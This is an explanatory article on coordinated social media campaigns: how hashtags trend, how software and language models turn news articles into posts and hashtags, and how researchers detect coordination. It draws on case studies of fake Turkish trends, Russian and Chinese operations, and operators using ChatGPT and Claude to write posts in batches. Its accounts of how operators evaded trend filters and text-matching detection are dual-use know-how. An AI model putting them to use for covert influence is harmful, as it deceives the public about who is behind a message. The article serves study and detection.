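# Automatically generated posts and hashtags in coordinated social media campaigns, and how they are detected

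## Hashtags, amplification and what counts as a coordinated campaign

Coordinated amplification means several accounts acting together to make a message more visible. The accounts usually publish many short posts that carry the same link, slogan or hashtag. People have long run such campaigns by hand, but a program can now take a news article, write a batch of short posts about it and suggest hashtags for each one. Newsrooms use tools like this to promote their reporting, and covert campaigns use them to make an opinion look more popular than it is. The posts can look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the accounts as well as the text.

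### Hashtags and trending lists

A hashtag is a word or unspaced phrase with a # sign in front of it. According to the help pages of X (formerly Twitter), a hashtag on the platform marks a post as relating to a topic so that other people can follow the conversation in search. Anyone can create a hashtag or add an existing one to any post.

A popular hashtag can also enter the trending list, the platform's automatically compiled list of topics or hashtags whose use is rising fast. The trending list amplifies a topic by showing it to people who have never heard of it, whereas search reaches only people who are already looking for it.

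Under that definition, a hashtag can be widely used without trending if its use isn't rising fast enough. In 2010 many users suspected Twitter of blocking #wikileaks, because everyone seemed to be talking about WikiLeaks and the hashtag was missing from the trending list. Twitter denied it and explained that its algorithm compared how fast the conversation about a term was growing with the baseline level on an average day. People had already been posting heavily about WikiLeaks for a while, and the increase that week wasn't steep enough.

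Twitter didn't publish a formula, but a simplified one shows the effect. Suppose the score is this hour's posts divided by a normal hour's posts. A football club's hashtag that normally gets 10,000 posts an hour and now gets 11,000 scores 1.1. A new slogan that normally gets 5 posts an hour and now gets 1,000 scores 200, even though the club's hashtag has eleven times as many posts. So a fairly small group posting at the same time can, in principle, outscore a large group posting steadily.

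The real system is more complicated, partly to stop that trick. According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, the software first breaks posts into phrases and removes posts from accounts classed as not credible, such as new accounts with few followers. It then counts each remaining phrase over several lengths of time and gives it a trend score. To choose trends for a particular user, it adds that score to a measure of how well the topic matches the user's interests, giving the match 50% more weight than the trend score. Finally, machine learning models reorder the results to increase engagement.

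By default, X tailors its list of trending topics to each user, so a screenshot of a hashtag "trending" on somebody's phone may mean that people across the country are discussing it, or only that X predicted this person would like it. The location-based list, which X doesn't tailor to the user, is better evidence for judging a claim about a campaign, though it still measures a rise in use and can't show how many people hold an opinion.

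Elon Musk, who owns X, urged users in December 2024 to stop using hashtags (Kumar, 2025, *'Esthetic nightmare'*). X then banned them from paid advertisements from June 27, 2025, though the ban did not apply to ordinary posts (NDTV, 2025). An investigator who looks only at hashtags on X is therefore relying on a habit that the platform's owner discourages.

### Posts on X and on Parler

A standard post on X holds up to 280 characters, plus images, video, links and mentions of other accounts. Users can also repost someone else's post to their own followers, which was called a "retweet" on Twitter. The character limit matters for detection because a headline, a link and two hashtags leave little room for original wording, so two strangers sharing the same article can easily produce nearly the same text.

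Parler, a smaller network popular with American conservatives, allowed longer posts than Twitter. According to *Coordinating Narratives and the Capitol Riots on Parler* (Ng, Cruickshank and Carley, 2021), a post was called a "parley", a repost an "echo" and the equivalent of a like an "upvote". Posts and comments could each run to 1,000 characters, and hashtags worked much as they did on Twitter.

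John Matze and Jared Thomson launched Parler in 2018 as a free speech alternative to the big platforms, with backing from the conservative investor Rebekah Mercer. After supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Google and Apple pulled the app from their stores, and Amazon stopped hosting the site at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on January 10. Ng and colleagues give the shutdown date as January 11, which it already was on the East Coast. Shortly before the shutdown, outsiders copied a huge number of public posts, which is why a fairly small network appears so often in research on matching text.

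Parler came back online in February 2021 on what the company called "sustainable, independent technology", according to Reuters' *Social media app Parler crawls back online on 'independent technology'* (2021). It went offline again in April 2023, when the media company Starboard bought it. Fortune (2023) reported another sale that December, to a group that planned to relaunch it early the next year, and an invitation-only app followed in April 2024. In 2025 the company was trying to raise up to $50 million before a planned stock market listing, according to a promotional notice, TechMediaBreaks' *Parler Technologies, Inc. Launches $50 Million Private Placement* (2025). Law360's *Parler Ex-CEO Wins $11M Over Ouster From Social Media Site* reported that in October 2026 a Nevada jury found Matze was owed nearly $11.1 million for the stake he lost when his partners forced him out.

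### Four properties that people confuse

People faked popular support long before either platform existed. In 1985 the Texas senator Lloyd Bentsen received many cards and letters promoting insurance companies' interests, and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. "Astroturfing" has since meant hiding the sponsor of a message so that it seems to come from ordinary people.

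A "Twitter bomb", a term from 2008, is a flood of similar posts with the same hashtag from many accounts, usually meant to make the topic trend. In one early case, nine fake accounts sent 929 posts in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that attacked the Massachusetts politician Martha Coakley. But real people post Twitter bombs too. Barack Obama's staff organized one during the 2011 debt ceiling fight, and climate activists have done the same.

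So the first term is about deception and the second is about volume, and neither tells you whether a machine wrote the posts or whether they were true. It helps to separate four properties:

- **Automated**: software writes or sends the posts.
- **Coordinated**: several accounts act together.
- **Inauthentic**: the accounts mislead people about who is behind them.
- **False**: the content of the posts is untrue.

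Any of these can turn up without the others. Here is how they apply to four simple cases:

| Case | Automated | Coordinated | Inauthentic | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newsroom's scheduled posts | Yes | No | No | No |
| A fan club's hashtag day | No | Yes | No | No |
| A paid network of fake voters sharing a true article | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| One person spreading a false rumor | No | No | No | Yes |

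A newspaper's account might post at 9:00 every morning because a program sends the posts, but the account carries the newspaper's name. If the paper's sports and politics accounts join in, the posting is also coordinated, and everyone can still see who is doing it. A fan club might agree on a day and a hashtag, and several thousand real fans then post nearly the same thing. Their activity will look very suspicious on a graph, even though it is honest.

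The case of the fake voters is easy to misjudge because there is nothing wrong with the article. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a real example, in which a Russian-run network promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, to audiences in the United States. Fact-checking those articles would not have exposed the network, because the deception was about who was sharing them.

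The person spreading the rumor, by contrast, may believe every word and post it under their own name. This isn't a coordinated campaign, even though the rumor could easily do more damage than the fake voters.

A bot detector would flag a newsroom's automated posts, and a fact-checker would flag a false rumor. Software that looks for accounts behaving alike would flag both a fan club and a group of fake voters, but it can't distinguish them by behavior alone. The difference is that the fake voters are inauthentic, and inauthenticity is the hardest property to observe from outside. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, notes that actors can misrepresent themselves and conceal their intent, but their actions are usually visible. Detection methods therefore mostly rely on actions, and someone has to establish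 identity and intent afterwards.

In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues treat harm as independent of authenticity. Some hate groups are authentic but harmful because they organize openly under their own identities. Protesters in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape government surveillance, and they consider this inauthentic behavior largely harmless.

### Meta's definition and the academic one

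The best-known official term is "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Facebook, now Meta, introduced it in July 2018 while announcing further action against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that had exploited the platform around the 2016 US election. The company's first definition, a few months later, covered groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In 2019 the company added the requirement that fake accounts be "central to the operation". Meta's current wording covers coordinated networks of assets, such as accounts and pages, "working together to mislead people using false identities".

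Meta's definition requires several assets, joint action and false identities. The posts don't have to be false or automated. Meta stresses that it enforces the rule based on behavior, regardless of what the network posts or whether its operators are foreign or domestic. Because the definition counts assets instead of people, one person running accounts for twenty invented voters can qualify. Real fans posting together don't qualify, even if there are twenty thousand of them, because they aren't using false identities.

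In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organized to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, with no intention of going. They inflated the expected attendance, and the campaign ended up with an embarrassing number of empty seats. The prank was clearly coordinated and deceptive. But according to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company wouldn't have treated it as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and weren't trying to mislead Facebook users.

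Facebook also used categories other than "coordinated inauthentic behavior". In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020), then the company's head of security policy, described a lesser tier of plain "inauthentic behavior" and acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. In 2021 the company added "coordinated social harm", for networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break its rules and cause harm.

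Other platforms defined violations differently. Twitter's 2018 term, "information operation", required a reliable link to a government or state-linked actor, so a purely commercial network of fake voters would not have qualified. Google and Twitter both took down parts of Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. Reddit noted that the same campaign's content was low-quality and one-sided, but declined to call it a rule violation. A platform that reports no coordinated inauthentic behavior may therefore still have had plenty of coordination that its own rule doesn't cover.

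Academic usage is broader, though Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, trace the concept to platform governance, Meta's in particular, and describe how researchers adopted and adapted it. Most studies still borrow Facebook's 2018 wording. Those that write their own definition tend to require similar behavior but not deception. Mannocci and colleagues tabulate these definitions in their survey: one team looks for a "surprising lack of independence" between users, another for "anomalous levels of coincidental behavior", and a third for users who take the same actions within minutes of each other. Under definitions like these, the fan club counts as coordinated, and so do volunteers sharing information after an earthquake. The survey's own framework also covers unplanned viral trends, where people copy what they see.

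The broad definition of coordination suits researchers who only have public data, because they can measure similarity but can't check anyone's identity. However, calling similarity "surprising" or "anomalous" requires a baseline for how alike the accounts would look if nobody had organized anything. Mannocci and colleagues say the field has no well-defined model of that baseline, and that each definition tends to follow from the technique its inventors were using. If researchers search for matching hashtags, coordination in their study more or less means matching hashtags, so "coordinated accounts" can mean quite different things in two papers.

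### Precision, recall and false positives

Detection methods make mistakes under any definition of a coordinated campaign, and three terms help describe them. Precision is the share of flagged posts or accounts that belong to the campaign. Recall is the share of the campaign's posts or accounts that the method flags. A false positive is a flagged post or account that doesn't belong to the campaign.

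Suppose 100,000 accounts use a hashtag and 500 of them belong to a covert network. A detection method flags 800 accounts, 400 of which are in the network. Its recall is 400 out of 500, or 80%, but its precision is 400 out of 800, or 50%, so half of the flagged accounts are not in the network. A stricter threshold would usually reduce these false positives but miss more of the network. The method classifies 99.5% of all the accounts correctly, but that figure is misleading because flagging no accounts would give the same result.

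Which mistake is worse depends on how the results are used. An analyst drawing up a list of leads can tolerate low precision, because somebody will check each account before anyone acts on it, but a platform that suspends accounts automatically can't. The innocent accounts it suspends are likely to be the ones that behave most like a campaign, such as those of fans and protesters. For that reason, Giglietto and colleagues list the silencing of activism among the main risks of this work.

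## How software turns a news article into posts and hashtags

To promote a news article automatically, a program has to pick out the important words, choose hashtags and cut the text to a length the platform allows. Researchers built separate tools for these jobs well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model, an AI system that produces text, can now do all three in one step. The separate steps explain why posts from the same system often resemble each other even when their wording differs.

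### Finding the keywords

One of the oldest methods still in common use is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives a high score to a word that is common in one article and rare everywhere else. The formula has several versions, and a simple one is:

TF-IDF = (uses of the word ÷ words in the article) × ln(articles in the collection ÷ articles containing the word)

Suppose a local paper publishes a 300-word story about a town council closing a reservoir to repair the dam. The word "reservoir" appears 6 times, so its term frequency is 6 ÷ 300, or 0.02. The program compares the story with a collection of 100,000 articles, 100 of which contain "reservoir". The word's score is 0.02 × ln(100,000 ÷ 100), or about 0.138. "Council" also appears 6 times, but 20,000 of the articles contain it, so its score is 0.02 × ln(100,000 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.032, less than a quarter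 as high. A word like "the" might appear 20 times, but if every article contains it, its score is zero because ln(1) is zero.

TF-IDF only counts strings of letters. Cai, Leckner and Björklund (2025), in *From precision to perception*, point out that it can't distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. It also can't suggest "drought" for an article that never uses the word. A newer tool called KeyBERT avoids the first problem by converting the article and each candidate word into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the words whose embeddings are closest to the article's. Users can also just ask a language model for keywords.

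Cai and colleagues compared keyword-picking methods by asking UK residents to choose keywords from five short Guardian articles and treating the ten most popular choices for each article as the right answers. TF-IDF, a simple counting formula, had a precision of 0.56, meaning that 56% of the keywords it picked were among those answers. KeyBERT scored 0.54 and Llama 2, a language model from 2023, only 0.40. A much newer model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did best, with 0.64, but the test covered only fifty keywords, so its lead over TF-IDF was about four words.

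In *Letting the Data Speak*, Arana-Catania, Conisbee and Kidd (2026) labeled an Oxford archive of Second World War stories, and the newer methods did even worse. The statistical methods had high precision but low recall, and the neural networks scored lower on both. So an investigator shouldn't assume that a system needs an advanced model to produce sensible keywords.

News articles are also unusually easy to process because reporters put the main point at the top. *Learning-to-Rank for Real-Time High-Precision Hashtag Recommendation for Streaming News* (Ifrim, Shi and Hurley, 2016) describes a system that recommends Twitter hashtags for news articles as they come out. The system takes keywords only from the headline, the subheadline and the first sentence. It keeps the nouns, joins them into pairs and ranks the pairs by their average TF-IDF score. Pairs help because a search for "reservoir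 dam" returns far less irrelevant material than a search for "reservoir".

Ifrim, Shi and Hurley compared their method with a simpler version that did not pick out nouns. Over 300 articles, their method found an average of about 1,871 related tweets per article, against 754 for the simpler version. The text of the tweets it found was also closer to the articles.

### Choosing the hashtags

A program needs some idea of which hashtags other people are using. It could turn the keyword "reservoir" into #reservoir, but people discussing a reservoir closure might all be using #HosepipeBan, and the post won't show up when they search for that hashtag. *A Comprehensive Review on Hashtag Recommendation* (Bansal, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) sorts nearly 150 studies of this problem by method. In practice, the methods differ mainly in whether the software copies hashtags from similar posts, picks them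 from a fixed list or writes new ones.

A news system built by Ifrim, Shi and Hurley copies hashtags from similar posts. It searches recent tweets for an article's keywords, collects the hashtags from the matching tweets and scores each hashtag on 14 measures. These include how closely the tweets match the article, how popular the hashtag is and how fast its use is growing. Growth is the change in the number of relevant tweets containing the hashtag from one five-minute window to the next, divided by the earlier number. If a hashtag appeared in 20 relevant tweets in one window and 30 in the next, its growth is 0.5, and the system projects 45 for the window after that.

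On five test days, people judged the system's top suggested hashtag relevant for 87% to 90% of the articles that received one. But 23% to 39% of the articles received no suggestion because no hashtag scored high enough.

The suggested hashtags also change over time. Ifrim, Shi and Hurley give the example of a plane crash in southern France, which Twitter users first tagged #planecrash and #france before switching to #germanwings and #4u9525, the airline and flight number. An account that ran the same article through the same system a day later could easily have received different hashtags.

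Some tools pick hashtags from a fixed list that developers choose in advance, using a classifier trained to predict which ones fit a post. This is reasonable for broad topics like #football, but the classifier can't suggest a hashtag invented that morning, and most hashtags are too rare for it to learn. Bansal and colleagues cite an analysis of 36,000 tweets in which over 80% of the hashtags occurred five times or fewer. Developers often respond by shortening the list, which pushes the tool's users toward the same few hashtags.

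A language model can write new hashtags piece by piece, so it isn't limited to a list, but it may write an accurate hashtag that nobody uses. *RIGHT* (Fan, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. #KobeDead and #KobeDeath both described the event correctly, but only #KobeDead caught on.

The system in *RIGHT* finds the ten tweets in a database that are most similar to a new post, scores their hashtags, and gives the best ones to a language model along with the post, which the model then writes hashtags for. Each score starts with how similar the tweets and hashtag are to the new post. To favor hashtags that are already popular among those tweets, the system multiplies the score by 1 + (f − 1)/10, where f is the number of times the hashtag appears in them. A hashtag that appears six times has its score multiplied by 1.5, while one that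 appears once gets no boost.

Fan and colleagues tested the methods on 11,328 English tweets and 2,000 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, mostly from media outlets, other organizations and influencers. They compared the suggested hashtags with the ones the original posters had used. The table below shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are low if either is low. For retrieval and for the combined system, it shows the best version on each dataset.

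| Method | Twitter, top suggestion | Twitter, top five | Weibo, top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a list of known hashtags | 12.4% | 15.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGPT alone | 9.7% | 26.1% | 7.9% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved hashtags | 22.4% | 31.1% | 26.2% |
| Language model trained on this task | 29.8% | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| Trained model with retrieved hashtags | 30.6% | 43.2% | 53.9% |

An F1 score of 30.6% is pretty good here, because the maximum for a single suggestion is about 40%. The English tweets had about four hashtags each, and one suggestion can match only one of them, so even a perfect guess would have a precision of 100% but a recall of about 25%.

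The test used GPT-3.5, an old version of ChatGPT, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current models. Showing the models which hashtags other people were using helped ChatGPT much more than the model already trained on hundreds of thousands of tagged posts, at least on Twitter. Zheng, Mekala and colleagues (2021) tried a related idea, retrieving news articles published before the post, which helps with events that are too new for the model's training data.

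Li (2025), in *Analyzing Mismatch Between Human and LLM-Predicted Hashtags*, tested a version of the language model Qwen-3 on 1,586 YouTube video descriptions related to tobacco. For each description, the model had to choose from #cigarette, #vaping, #tobacco and #swisher (a cigar brand). It matched the creator's hashtag 55.19% of the time. Li checked whether emotional language explained the misses and found no significant difference.

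A simpler possible explanation for low scores is that most of these studies count only exact matches. #tobacco is a sensible hashtag for a video about cigarettes, but the test counts it as an error if the creator's label was #cigarette. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a reader would find the hashtags strange.

Scores from different papers also can't be compared. *HaRNaT* (Gupta and Chakraverty, 2025) checks hashtags against current news and reports an average precision of 84% with one classifier and 80% with another. These scores don't show that its system is better than one scoring 55% or 31%, because the three systems were tested on different tasks.

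### Shortening the text

The lazy way to shorten an article is to copy its headline or first sentence. Researchers call this extractive summarization, because every word comes from the source. Abstractive summarization means writing new sentences based on the source, which is what language models do. The distinction matters a lot for detection. If twenty accounts use the extractive method on one article, they will probably publish twenty identical posts. With the abstractive method, the reservoir story could turn into both of these:

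- "Swimmers lose their lake until October while crews fix the dam. #HosepipeBan"
- "Six months without the reservoir? The dam repairs had better be worth it. #HosepipeBan"

Apart from the hashtag, the only words they share are "the" and "dam".

Posts also vary with the platform's format. A version for Parler could be more than three times as long as a standard post on X and include several more details from the article, so two posts that look quite different may come from the same article.

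Researchers who evaluate generated posts face the same problem as investigators, since two posts can mean the same thing without sharing words. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) describes a test in which language models wrote posts in the name of 383 real Twitter users. The researchers compared these with each user's real posts, including some withheld from the model, using BLEU and ROUGE scores to measure word overlap and embeddings to measure similarity of meaning. The two reservoir posts above would score very low on word overlap, but a good embedding should still place them fairly close together.

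### What language models changed

Before language models, an operator who wanted a hundred differently worded posts needed people to write them. Most operators copied the same text instead, which exposed them. In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues predicted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that language models would make propaganda cheaper and harder to discover, because the software can write a new version every time. They also expected better writing from operators who don't know their audience's language or culture. The technical part of this forecast was clearly right, but what happened in real campaigns is a separate question.

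Cai and colleagues paid $0.61 to extract keywords from 5,986 articles with DeepSeek, or about a hundredth of a cent per article. Writing several posts about each article would cost more because the model has to produce more text, but it would still be far cheaper than paying a person. You can therefore no longer infer much from the price of the text about the size or budget of whoever is behind it.

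*LLM4Tag* (2025), which presents a tagging system for search, lists three weaknesses in earlier taggers that used language models: they missed relevant tags, handled new specialist knowledge poorly and gave no reliable measure of confidence in their tags. Retrieval is still useful because a model has no information about a hashtag too new to be in its training data unless other software looks it up. Retrieval is also the part of the process most likely to give different accounts the same hashtags.

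### Newsrooms and advertisers

Most of this technology exists for ordinary purposes. According to *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, writing headlines is the industry's main use of AI, and the Associated Press, The New York Times and The Washington Post all use it this way. Journalists can ask the software for several versions and develop the ideas from there.

*Developing Story* (2024) examines chatbot conversations that its researchers matched to published articles from two news agencies. At one agency, 83 of the 137 pieces of source material that journalists gave the chatbot came from outside the agency, including press releases and 18 articles by other news agencies. At the other, 21 of 45 did, including 15 articles by other agencies. One user published a machine-written headline unchanged. So even an ordinary news agency may give a language model someone else's article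 and publish the output.

Newsrooms add hashtags because they seem to work. Ifrim, Shi and Hurley ran an experiment in which their software automatically tweeted news headlines for three months. It randomly gave each headline no hashtag, the generic #news or the system's top recommendation. They then compared 5,000 tweets from each group:

| | No hashtag | #news | Recommended hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
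| Times shown to users | about 85,000 | about 85,000 | about 150,000 |
| Clicks on the link | about 300 | about 300 | about 750 |

The random assignment makes this much better evidence than the usual comparison of posts with and without hashtags. But the data come from one small account in 2015, and even the best group averaged only 30 views per tweet. Recommended hashtags can also help a newsroom after publication by grouping old articles about the same story so that readers and editors can find them.

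Advertisers use the same tools for contextual advertising, in which software extracts keywords from a web page and looks for matching ads, so a car company's ad can appear next to a car review rather than an article about a collision. The auction for the ad space takes about a tenth of a second, according to Cai and colleagues, which is one reason fast methods like TF-IDF are still used. Marketers also openly encourage large numbers of people to post the same hashtag. Li mentions the restaurant chain Chipotle's #GuacDance challenge, for which users made more than 250,000 videos that drew 430 million views.

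Finding the tool therefore doesn't establish what someone was using it for. For example, the research account in the headline experiment had existed for about a year at most when the paper came out, and it had posted 99,000 automated tweets to 438 followers. Three computer scientists were using it to test hashtags, though those numbers alone make it look like spam. A covert operator running identical software would have produced the same kind of posts.

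### Why a shared source leaves shared traces

If twenty accounts feed the reservoir story into the same system, they all start with the same link and facts. TF-IDF involves no randomness, so it returns the same keywords unless the comparison collection changes. The hashtag recommender searches the same pool of posts and favors the same popular tags. Most of the variety comes from the language model in the last step, which is still summarizing the same 300 words. One post may complain about the closure and another may joke about it, but both are likely to mention the dam and the October reopening. If the article gets the reopening date wrong, many of the posts will probably repeat the mistake.

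In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) detect coordination by looking for a surprising lack of independence between accounts. This can show up in shared links, images or hashtags, or in matching times or profile details. Their method doesn't depend on the accounts using the same sentences.

Some overlaps between accounts mean much more than others. Pacheco and colleagues suggest giving less weight to popular items, since it isn't suspicious for many accounts to mention the same celebrity. One option they name is IDF, the second half of TF-IDF. In a group of 100,000 accounts, a hashtag that 20,000 of them use would get a weight of ln(5), or about 1.6, while a link that only 100 of them share would get ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The rare link counts for more for the same reason that "reservoir" ranked above "council" as a keyword.

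Hashtag recommenders make this weighting more important because they create overlap between accounts that aren't coordinating. If a popular tool suggests #HosepipeBan to everybody who writes about the reservoir, thousands of strangers may use it. The overlap could also come from people using the local newspaper's share button. Even when accounts are working together, the overlap doesn't prove that software is running them. Pacheco and colleagues found mixtures of likely bots and humans in their case studies, and they recommend inspecting each suspicious group by hand.

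If fifty accounts share the reservoir story with #HosepipeBan, their owners most likely live nearby. That becomes harder to believe if the same fifty accounts also share a dozen obscure articles about other towns, with the same unusual hashtags and talking points each time. Even then, the accounts might be run by volunteers for a water charity who all use its posting tool.

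## What documented campaigns did and how far they reached

### Fake trends in Turkey

Operators faked popularity on a large scale years before software could write a convincing post. From 2015, they pushed thousands of slogans and advertisements onto Twitter's trending list for Turkey. Their posts combined random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", with the hashtag they wanted to promote. The posts only had to get past Twitter's spam filter, so it didn't matter that no reader would take them for real opinions.

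Few people saw the posts, because the operators deleted them within minutes. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) defines this kind of attack by five conditions: many posts contain the same keyword, they all appear within a short period, their text comes from a template or a generator, they all disappear within a short period, and each stays up only briefly. Twitter counted posts for its trending list without checking whether they still existed, so anyone who clicked on the trend found no sign of what had put it there. A follow-up study, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), reports that the posts usually went up within a single minute and were deleted before the keyword reached the list.

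To find out how common this was, Elmas and colleagues combined a record of Turkish trends since July 2013 with an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also logged deletions. They checked 2,010 trends by hand, found 182 that had started with an attack, and trained a classifier to find the rest. In total, they found more than 19,000 fake trends involving at least 108,000 accounts. These made up at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten global trends.

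Some of the accounts belonged to real people who had lost control of them. The researchers signed up a test account for a "free followers" scheme that collected passwords, and over the next six months the account automatically posted and deleted 563 tweets. The agencies selling places on the trending list were easy to find on Google.

The 47% figure counts places on a list, which didn't guarantee attention. How far a hashtag spread depended on whether real people picked it up. Only bots posted #SamsununAdresiMacellanCafe, an advertisement for a café. #İstanbulunUmuduİmamoğlu, a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election rerun, also started with bots, but it reached the wider public after popular users adopted it. #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out!") spread because it caused a national outcry. The researchers told Twitter about the attacks in 2019 and again in 2020, but the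 attacks were still going on in February 2021.

### A fake newsroom on Parler and Gab

In a much smaller campaign before the 2020 US election, Russian operators set up a fake far-right news outlet, the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens (NAEBC), and promoted it with social media accounts that supported Donald Trump and attacked Joe Biden. Reuters and Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, exposed the campaign that October. Graphika's *Step into My Parler* describes it as the first known Russian activity on Parler and on Gab, another small network popular with the far right.

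According to Axios' *Russia eyes far-right U.S. social media networks* (2020), NAEBC's accounts had 14,000 followers on Parler and 3,000 on Gab, both small networks, by late September, while its main Twitter account had fewer than 200 when Twitter removed it. Follower counts don't show how many people read a post, or how many of the followers were real. Even if all 14,000 Parler followers were real and read the posts, that would be a tiny audience for an operation aimed at a national election.

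A few people could have run all of this by hand, but the timing of their posts left evidence of coordination. Graphika's *Posing as Patriots* links a later set of accounts on the forum patriots.win to NAEBC because both sets repeatedly posted the same unusual content within minutes or seconds of each other. The two sets took turns posting first, which would be odd if they were independent and one was simply copying the other. Graphika had only medium confidence in the link. In December 2022 it described 35 accounts on Gab, Gettr, Parler and Truth Social, likely run by the same people, who had evidently continued after being exposed in 2020.

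### Old accounts posing as US voters

Some campaigns in 2026 weren't much more automated than NAEBC. Shortly before that year's midterm elections, Graphika's *The #Americans* identified three sets of X accounts linked to the Chinese propaganda effort Spamouflage. Some of the accounts posed as American voters, and others reposted or replied to them.

All three sets relied on accounts that already had a history:

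- SpeedySMM, with 13,700 followers, looked like the replacement for an account X had already removed. It posted divisive content about US politics.
- Four accounts that used to post standard Spamouflage material were promoting a conservative persona called Josiah Taylor, who had 14,700 followers.
- Coolture, a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers, went quiet from 2022 to 2024 and came back posting about American politics. It supported Trump, opposed him and backed the American Communist Party.

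Posts in all three sets contained full-width punctuation, the extra-wide commas and periods that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. This suggests that people typed at least some of the posts. Graphika mentions one AI-generated video, but its evidence doesn't depend on automation.

Most of the likes, replies and reposts came from other accounts in the same network. Only SpeedySMM regularly got engagement from real users as well as fake ones. Coolture's 200,000 followers gave the operators a large potential audience, but those people had followed an account about Philippine culture, and the follower count doesn't show whether any of them paid attention to the new posts.

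### Posts written with ChatGPT

At the next level of automation, a language model writes the posts while people decide what to say and where to publish it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who worked this way.

According to OpenAI, the first group was likely the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted them with hashtags such as #datacenters and #capacityauction, next to links to real news stories. The other group produced comments and cartoons criticizing US tariffs and technology policy. One of its members called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood a website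 with coordinated comments.

Most of these posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution framework that rates operations from one to six by how far their content spreads. Category One means the content stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its original community.

OpenAI has a stake in this finding, since it needs data centers and one of the networks was spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT user data. That makes its low estimate of the campaign's reach more believable, because reporting a bigger threat would have served the company better. The finding is also very little evidence about other critics of data centers. OpenAI itself describes the debate as legitimate, and an American who posted the same article about electricity prices was probably just concerned about their own bill.

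In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a more elaborate project. Russian operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The posts appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. ChatGPT didn't write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere rather than written by the institute's experts. One article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname, untranslated.

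The operation's measured audience varied widely by platform. Typical posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta investigated the same institute after a tip from OpenAI and removed 24 accounts and pages. About 200 accounts followed the Facebook pages and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts, although the operators had spent around $6,400 on ads. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, which it uses for operations on several platforms with some signs of reaching real people.

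### Batches and production lines

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used the company's language model, Claude. Most had made the writing routine by using standing instructions, fixed formats or custom software. Anthropic chose the operations because they were notable, so they aren't a representative sample.

| Operation | Who Anthropic linked it to | Output or accounts | Breakout category |
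|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan politics | One unidentified operator who also did marketing | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| Fake local news on six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 websites and over 320 X accounts | Two |
| Malaysian elections | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | About 1,000 X accounts | Two |
| Iranian opposition | People tied to the exiled group MEK | Instagram networks and a cloned Telegram account | Two |
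| Bangladeshi politics | One supporter of the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Muslim Brotherhood and Sudan | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts | Three |
| Iranian state messaging | Three state propaganda institutions | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator | Daily radio content | Four |
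| Russian state media | Staff and contractors using four Claude accounts | Articles and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

The Kenyan case most closely resembles the software described earlier, which turns one text into many posts with hashtags. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude returned 50 posts at a time, meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices, with the hashtags #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya. The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. Anthropic found no government involvement.

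Anthropic says the Kenyan campaign failed to reach or influence any real people, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Anthropic could see the operator's requests. By its own account, though, once the posts go live it can no longer see an operation directly and depends on public data and other companies. It can reasonably say that it found no sign of real engagement, but it can't know that nobody read the posts.

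LKM Company's software took real news stories by journalists, used Claude to rewrite them with a political slant, and published the results on about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms. Sometimes it rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Each website had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the posts. Anthropic concluded that the company took whichever side its customers paid for, although Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customers were.

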